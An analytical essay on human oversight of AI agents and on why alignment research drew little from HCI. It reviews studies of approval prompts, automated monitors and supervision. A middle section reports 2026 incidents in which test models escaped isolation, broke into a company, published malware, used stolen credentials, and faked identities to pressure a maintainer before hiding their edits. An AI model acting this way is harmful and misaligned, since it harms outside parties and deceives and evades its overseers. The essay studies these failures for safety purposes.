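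Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but many of their extra checks could not have exposed the mistake. In one task, the code for a customer's bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Better programmers fixed more defects, but people with more experience using agents did not.

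Participants were more alert just after something had gone wrong. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, though Bainbridge's argument would predict it. Professional developers may make the same mistake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that they sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct.

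Showing people more of an agent's work does not necessarily help them supervise it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research that lists every step it takes and lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. In one task, users had to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant believed a log entry that three items were in a shopping basket when there were two.

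The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident in the agent than users of the old display were. The test was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. In the earlier tests, though, people had often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked reasonable. Research on overreliance found a similar effect, with explanations making people more likely to agree with wrong advice.

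### Why approval prompts fail

Many agents ask for permission before each action that might matter. Suppose a long session produces 200 requests, one of them for a harmful action, and a tired user has a 50 per cent chance of catching it. Now suppose an automated filter passes only 20 requests to the user and has a 90 per cent chance of including the harmful one. With a tenth as many requests to read, the user is more careful and has a 90 per cent chance of catching the harmful one if it arrives. The overall chance of stopping the harmful action is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.

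The improvement depends entirely on the user's attention. If the user still caught only half, the overall chance would be 45 per cent, which is worse than having no filter.

Real users may do much worse than 50 per cent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. That figure proves little by itself, since a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.5 per cent. In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

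An automated check blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human review of every prompt would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6 per cent. In the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, people were most useful on cases where the AI was unsure. Here they added almost nothing, because they mostly caught commands that the software would have caught anyway.

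These results also bear on the off-switch game, in which a machine gains by deferring to a person only if the person's decision carries information. If one command in 200 is dangerous, and people reject 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and 3 per cent of the others, then a person's approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 0.50 to about 0.45 per cent.

The testers had less to lose than real users because they were working in a test environment on code that was not theirs. Anthropic sells the automated check, and its account of the experiment omits how often the check blocked harmless commands. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant confirmation wears people out, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still get through. He also wants more independent evidence for the company's claims about resisting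 attacks.

Many prompts also leave out what the user needs to know, so fatigue is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Because these are reports of trouble, they cannot show how often such prompts mislead people in ordinary use.

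Sometimes the harm comes from a combination of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report". The recipient is allowed and the name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions.

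| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

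Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence added about eight percentage points, which could be due to chance. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had much more reason to look closely than real users do.

More informative prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 of them would take a user almost two hours, compared with 54 minutes for the short descriptions. Twenty would take 11 minutes. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if something else has already reduced the number of prompts.

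Designers of agents could have learned about these weaknesses from computer security as well as from human factors. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2010 and 2012 which found that people accept consent messages that look familiar, and that few phone users pay attention to the permissions an app requests when they install it.

### Rules, pauses and interruptions

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let users set rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user for approval. A third group wrote rules for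 spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves everything | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model screens the actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user writes rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, yet people who reviewed only the actions it referred blocked no more of those seven than people who had to approve every action. This goes against the assumption that a shorter list makes users more careful. But the study took about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may not be enough to tire anyone.

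The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve every action. The experiment does not explain the difference. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Some participants may also have wanted unrequested extras, such as a lounge pass.

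An agent can decide for itself when to ask the user, as in Horvitz's mixed-initiative designs, instead of following fixed rules. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built Morae, a web agent for blind and low-vision people, who cannot easily watch what an agent is doing on the screen. In an earlier field study, a participant asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water, and it picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours or their ratings. Morae pauses at such points, describes the options and lets the user choose.

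Ten blind or low-vision people compared Morae with Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time. With Morae, they completed an average of 5.5 tasks, compared with 3.9 with Operator, and made more choices that matched their preferences. They also took longer with Morae, 129 seconds compared with 87.

In a separate test on 256 tasks, about 60 per cent of Morae's pauses came at the right moment, and it made about 70 per cent of the pauses it should have made. It completed 45 per cent of the tasks that needed no pause, compared with 56 per cent for Operator, partly because it sometimes stopped unnecessarily. Morae used GPT-4o, and a newer model would probably judge better when to pause. A designer would still have to decide how many unnecessary questions to accept for each useful one. One participant was happy to let the agent carry on alone, but thought that other blind users might want it to stop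 more often.

Claude Code also stops to ask users for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason, in 35 per cent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that it may not be asking at the right moments. These questions depend on the agent noticing that it is unsure, so they do not protect the user from an agent that is confidently wrong or pursuing a goal of its own.

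In the same data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

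More interruptions could plausibly mean that users are paying closer attention, but they need not, because someone who has stopped approving steps has to interrupt to correct anything. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of these figures shows how many mistakes users missed.

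By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. This doesn't necessarily mean that users trust the agent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. An agent that treated such approvals as preferences would misjudge what users want. *SPEAR* raises this danger with the personal card.

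Other organisations keep their agents under closer control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation.

### What automated monitoring leaves for people

Anthropic responded to the failure of its prompts by largely removing them. In August 2026 it made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The check allows routine actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than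 under the old default.

Anthropic replaced the human reviewer with a classifier, a remedy typical of an AI company. Hossain and colleagues, working in HCI, kept the reviewer and redesigned the prompt. The two studies used different tasks, so their results do not show which remedy is better. Anthropic compared its classifier with people using an ordinary permission prompt and reports no comparison with people using a better one.

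Its evidence from real use is weaker than its experiment, because users chose between manual approval and the automated check, and a language model graded the harm. Among sessions that safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. People who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work, which could explain some of the difference.

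Bainbridge's problem remains. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A person who may have approved nothing for hours then has to judge a series of actions that the software classified as dangerous. Someone also has to find out what the check misses. Anthropic paid the safety company Apollo Research to test it with synthetic attacks, and after improvements the proportion of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Ordinary users could not do this testing, so responsibility for that part of oversight moves to developers and outside auditors.

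Dhanorkar's study of developers divides their oversight into setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Automated checks mainly take over the live monitoring. Planning seems to suit people better than live monitoring, since Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. A plan is easier to disagree with than a command because judging it depends on what the user wants, which no classifier can determine in advance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users often changed their idea of a correct result as the task went on.

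People also still review the agent's finished code, as engineers do at Adobe and Nuro, two companies that use the automated check. The experiment with silent defects suggests that reviewers will miss many mistakes unless they test for the particular things that could go wrong.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, so asking people only about those would make few demands on them. However, Claude made that estimate by looking at actions one at a time, and the example of the auditor's file shows that an action can look harmless until someone knows what came before it.

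## Does the separation explain the gaps?

Alignment researchers paid little attention to the screens raters use to compare answers, or to how much chatbot users rely on what they read. The historical explanation is that they took their questions from AI, which had long been separate from HCI. But other causes could have left the same gaps. Alignment researchers may have thought other dangers were worse, or had nothing to gain from slow studies of people. HCI researchers may have had little to tell them about powerful AI. Alignment may also have begun so far outside the universities that its founders missed most neighbouring fields, including HCI. All of these explanations could be partly true, but we would expect each to leave gaps in different places.

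### Machines with the wrong goals

Many alignment researchers passed over interfaces because they expected the worst failures to come from capable systems with the wrong goals. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found that their most common account of an existential catastrophe was a takeover by an unaligned AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that people in the field tend to describe it in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, rather than as any project to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Few of these researchers set out to prevent harms such as a tenant losing a month's rent because of a chatbot's bad summary.

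A commenter on a 2024 blog post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman imagined a powerful system that nobody fully understands, with a component whose goal conflicts with people's goals. If the system were clever enough to manipulate people to achieve that goal, the commenter could not see how a better user interface would help. An interface shows only what the system reports and what someone has thought to measure. If an agent lies about its plan, a clearer layout makes the false plan easier to read but doesn't reveal that it is false.

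On this view, alignment researchers would have ignored ordinary users even if HCI and AI had been one field, but they would still have studied people wherever the plan for controlling capable AI relied on human judgement. Irving and Askell's 2019 call for experiments on the judges of AI debates fits that expectation well, but the early work on RLHF does not. The reward came from raters' choices, so anyone worried about AI learning the wrong goals had a strong reason to ask how the rating interface affected those choices.

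### Attacks on real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. These tests give an agent a hacking task, often finding information hidden on another machine, and let it choose the method.

OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they did so to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

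Anthropic's models could get out more easily. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, decided to publish a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and tried to obtain money for a phone number so that it could get an address. It eventually found a free email provider and uploaded the package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

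At AISI, agents took actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

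These incidents support the alignment researchers' priorities in one important respect, because clearer information would not reliably have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic reran the model from various points in its attack with altered evidence (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One type of automated monitor would have missed the attack because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

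However, the incidents do not quite match the failure that alignment researchers feared most, a machine with a secret purpose. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the problem they had been given. This is closer to Wiener's magic that grants wishes literally. Even so, AISI's agent deceived people to finish its task, so a system can be deceptive without a hidden goal.

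Human mistakes also made the attacks possible. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and nobody watched the logs as the tests ran. The prompts did not state which systems the models were allowed to attack, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept them off the internet. In Terry and colleagues' terms, this omission is a failure of specification. A better specification might have been enough to stop one model, Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

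AISI had deliberately left internet access open because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI had raised an alert earlier, on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Whether they were careless depends partly on how many harmless alerts they had already seen, as it does for Parasuraman and Riley's pilots, who faced false alarms.

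A person also prevented the worst outcome at AISI, where a maintainer refused the malicious code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Anthropic, though, had too many records for people to search by hand. The company eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first automated pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 77 years at one minute each.

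Anthropic changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. It admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It still thought that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But a better model would have stopped even without that isolation.

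Alignment researchers can therefore point to these incidents to justify studying models' reasoning before studying ordinary users. But the incidents are no reason to neglect the people who supervise the most dangerous systems. If researchers expect models to misbehave during tests, they should want to know how test staff respond to alarms.

### Is alignment HCI under another name?

Gilbert's claim that alignment is a type of human-centred computing (HCC) leaves out superintelligence. It covers work such as learning reward functions that match what users want and building models that can explain themselves. He suggests that researchers may not need the word "alignment".

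His joke equation helps to show where the claim stops working. In simplified form it is:

{(AI, L) : AI minimises ∫ L(AI, h) dh over H} ⊂ HCC

Here H is the space of what people want, and L measures how badly an AI serves a given want, h. For each choice of L, the best AI is the one with the lowest total L across everything people want. Under the equation, every such pair of best AI and L is in HCC.

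Nobody can calculate that total, because developers can measure a model only on the cases they try. Suppose two models both do what users want in 10,000 test conversations, but one would behave differently in a situation that the tests never produced. The two would get the same score, and asking users more carefully what they want would not reveal the difference. Someone has to examine the models themselves or devise a test that exposes it. Alignment researchers who worry about hidden goals are working on this problem, which falls outside HCC as Gilbert describes it.

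Superhuman systems pose a different problem. HCC researchers learn whether a technology is good for people largely by observing and asking them. That works for a calendar, but less well for a plan so complicated that no user can tell whether it served them. Users' satisfaction would then be weak evidence that the plan was good for them.

Gilbert could fairly answer that he excluded these cases. If so, much of the dispute is about which problems "alignment" should cover. The 2026 incidents make the exclusion harder to maintain. Companies that build the systems Gilbert has in mind found their own models publishing malware. They also needed someone to notice that the instructions didn't say which targets were permitted, which is a familiar problem in HCC, so they need both kinds of research.

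Hullman took a position between Gilbert and his critics. She replied to the commenter that HCI covers much more than the final interface layer, because its researchers try to bring users' needs into every stage of design. But she did not expect HCI to solve many of the specific technical problems that machine-learning researchers call alignment.

### What researchers are rewarded for

Hullman thinks HCI could help machine-learning researchers most by making them reconsider their goals, which is not the help they want. She compares HCI researchers to a consulting statistician whose client brings a large, messy dataset and asks for a clever technique. The statistician answers that the client's question requires different data, which may be correct but means starting again.

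For narrower questions, such as how many answers to show a rater at once, Hullman suspects that the most useful research is in psychophysics (the study of how people perceive and compare stimuli) or decision science. Machine-learning researchers could probably find that research themselves, often more efficiently than by searching a field as large as HCI, so she does not blame them for doing without HCI researchers.

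When the commenter asked for cases in which HCI had changed a project's direction, Hullman described a display for experts on disease outbreaks. Its designers had assumed they should show numerical uncertainty. They found that a bigger source of uncertainty was data quality, which varied from place to place, and that only the experts' own knowledge accounted for it. The equivalent in RLHF might be discovering that raters don't know enough to judge an answer, so a finer rating scale wouldn't help.

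Hullman acknowledges that HCI researchers did not rescue a failed system in this case. The team had worked closely with users from the beginning and corrected its assumptions early. Researchers who start with users seldom have a serious mistake to show, which makes the value of HCI hard to prove to outsiders.

Hullman thinks alignment researchers have little reason to make the effort, because interdisciplinary work is slow and machine learning is moving faster than ever. She thinks it is up to HCI researchers to learn machine learning well enough to make concrete suggestions and to publish at its conferences. She was following this advice herself, spending much of her time on machine-learning papers. But Feng and colleagues found that HCI researchers as a group had already been moving towards machine learning for two decades, and there is little sign that machine-learning researchers moved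 towards them. Learning the other field's methods may be necessary for influence, but it hasn't been enough.

If incentives explain the gaps, we would expect researchers to study people when the results are worth money to them, and to neglect other slow disciplines as much as HCI. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers fits the first expectation, since permission prompts were interrupting users of a product the company sells. Jain's departure from Google DeepMind to pursue work whose early gains were modest also fits. A reader of Hullman's post added that large companies in regulated industries have growing reasons to review all kinds of harm, including whether users understand how uncertain a prediction is.

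However, incentives are partly tied to the history, because reviewers in AI and HCI came to reward different kinds of evidence while the fields were apart. The pace of AI is a more independent cause. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compares to three years in slower-moving fields. A year-long study of users would fit awkwardly with that pace even if AI and HCI were one field.

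### What HCI researchers chose to study

HCI researchers had their own reasons for not working on powerful AI. In 1970 Nicholas Negroponte of MIT argued that machines had to understand speech in order to understand their context, and that without that understanding they would be dangerous and unreliable. Grudin answered in 2009 that computers are not dangerous while they remain "tools controlled by people who understand the context". The 2026 tests did not meet this demanding condition, because the models acted outside their operators' control and Anthropic's staff did not know that the machines could reach the internet.

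Grudin had good grounds for doubting forecasts of powerful AI, since he had seen several generations of them fail. He noted that two well-known books from 1999, by Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, put machines smarter than humans 30 to 40 years away. He also cited a 2009 study by the main American AI society, which found almost unanimous agreement that no such machines were coming soon. He hoped researchers could keep exaggerated forecasts out of their work. Kurzweil's and Moravec's dates fall between about 2029 and 2039, which looks far less fanciful now than when Grudin was writing.

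Grudin also observed that CHI researchers mainly study a technology as it comes into wide use. Graphical interfaces existed from the early 1960s, but CHI researchers turned to them only after they succeeded commercially in 1985. Waiting was sensible for windows and menus because it did little harm. If researchers waited the same way with AI more capable than its users, they would start the research after the risk had arrived.

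Xu and Dainoff (2021), in *Enabling human-centered AI*, list further weaknesses in their own community's methods. HCI researchers concentrated on systems without AI, treated machines as assistive tools, and designed for behaviour they could anticipate. Many HCI professionals joined AI projects only after others had settled the requirements, and many did not know enough about AI to give useful advice. Xu and Dainoff also say that HCI lacked an effective way for operators to monitor an autonomous system and take over quickly in an emergency. After decades of study, human factors researchers evidently understood that problem much better than they could solve it.

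An alignment researcher who searched HCI for ways to supervise a more capable system would therefore have found little, as Shen and colleagues' literature review confirms. HCI's choices explain that gap well, but not why designers of agents made so little use of existing findings on monitoring reliable machines or on people's habit of accepting familiar consent messages. Those findings did not depend on any forecast about AI.

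Some of HCI's scepticism was itself a result of the separation. HCI researchers who had heard for years that talking computers would soon make their work pointless were unlikely to welcome another such forecast.

### Alignment's origins outside the universities

The separation of AI from HCI matters less if alignment did not begin in mainstream AI either. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to the study of existential risk and the related ideas of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions). It describes a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

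A computer science student could read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, take a job building language models and follow research on the AI safety community's forums without meeting an HCI researcher. The student might also meet few academic AI researchers outside that community.

The paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors were openly critical of the AI industry. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* includes a passage from the issue that attributes limits on what computer scientists can publish to the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". That is a reason for caution about the paper's tone, but its account of how people enter the field agrees with one from Transformer, a friendlier source whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer traces modern alignment to Yudkowsky's institute and says most academics dismissed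 the field until quite recently. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that they had regarded it as "very fringe".

Krueger had also asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Researchers in natural-language processing have complained that newcomers who study the internal workings of models "reinvent" existing methods. Gilbert made the same complaint about HCC, but this one comes from within AI, so the old division between AI and HCI cannot explain it. Both complaints would arise if a community mostly read its own work.

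Alignment's origins explain less about what happened after 2016. Machine-learning researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF and published it at a leading AI conference, and the Berkeley group that devised the off-switch game worked in a university. A background in philosophy did not make people indifferent to experiments either. Askell, who had trained as a philosopher, called for social scientists in 2019.

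### The same gap with systems safety engineering

Systems safety engineering is a useful comparison because it had no part in the rivalry between AI and HCI. Its practitioners, in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, treat safety as a property of the whole system of equipment, operators, procedures and organisations, a view associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson. Before a hazardous system goes into service, they may prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. People who did not design the system then look for flaws in the argument.

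Systems safety engineers would look at the 2026 incidents differently from most alignment researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, and The Decoder reports that a central question would be what "motives" drove the agents. A systems safety engineer would also ask who was responsible for checking the network and why nobody did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is closer to the engineer's approach. It points out that a single outside partner had built all four tests, and calls the incidents a problem in the supply chain for evaluations.

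Anthropic's safeguards also had a weakness that safety engineers call a common cause. Suppose a test has three protections, each failing one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If all three depend on the same assumption, which is wrong one time in ten, they fail together about one time in ten. Anthropic ran its models without the usual filters, which it says is safe only if the test is properly contained. It also told the models that nothing they could reach was real. Both decisions relied on the belief that the network was closed, and that belief was wrong.

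Alignment researchers knew about this field. The Berkeley group's 2016 paper on assistance games cites a study that Leveson co-wrote on the Therac-25 accidents. Since the incidents, AI companies have borrowed more of the field's methods. Anthropic describes its response as a "blameless postmortem", an investigation that looks for causes without blaming individuals. The remedies in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) include tighter network protections, better alerts and a centralised process for responding to incidents, alongside changes to how the company trains its models.

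If alignment researchers neglected systems safety about as much as HCI, the cause was probably something that affected both, such as the speed of AI research, a focus on the model, or the habit of reading work from their own community. The comparison is imperfect because systems safety and human factors are not independent cases, having grown up in the same industries and shared many ideas, and because nobody has measured the two gaps in the same way. Still, it counts against any explanation that relies on AI and HCI competing for grants and students.

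### Which gaps fit which explanation

Priorities and philosophical origins best explain the early theory, in which an overseer could only press a button. The theory concerned what a future machine would do about the button, and there were no users to observe. HCI's own choices best explain the shortage of research on supervising a system more capable than its user.

Incentives plausibly explain the gap in research on chatbot users. Companies could test a model for sycophancy or overconfidence in hours, while a study of whether users acted on its mistakes would have taken months. Priorities also contributed, since a user believing a wrong answer about tax is much less serious than a catastrophe. Incentives are also the most likely reason for badly designed permission prompts. The relevant findings came from computer security and human factors as well as HCI, so the separation between AI and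 HCI is too narrow an explanation.

Of these gaps, the separation best explains the neglect of the screens used in RLHF. Concern about wrong goals should have drawn attention to them, and effective altruism has no obvious bearing on how to lay out two video clips. The time needed from raters doesn't explain the neglect well either. Christiano and colleagues' experiments each took at most five hours of raters' time, so even ten more runs with a different display would have needed at most 50 hours. The remaining explanation is a habit, common in AI, of treating people as a source of data and the screen as a technical detail. This explanation is still imperfect, because HCI researchers had seldom studied comparisons of this kind, and Thomaz and Breazeal had presented their findings about human teachers at AI's own main conference.
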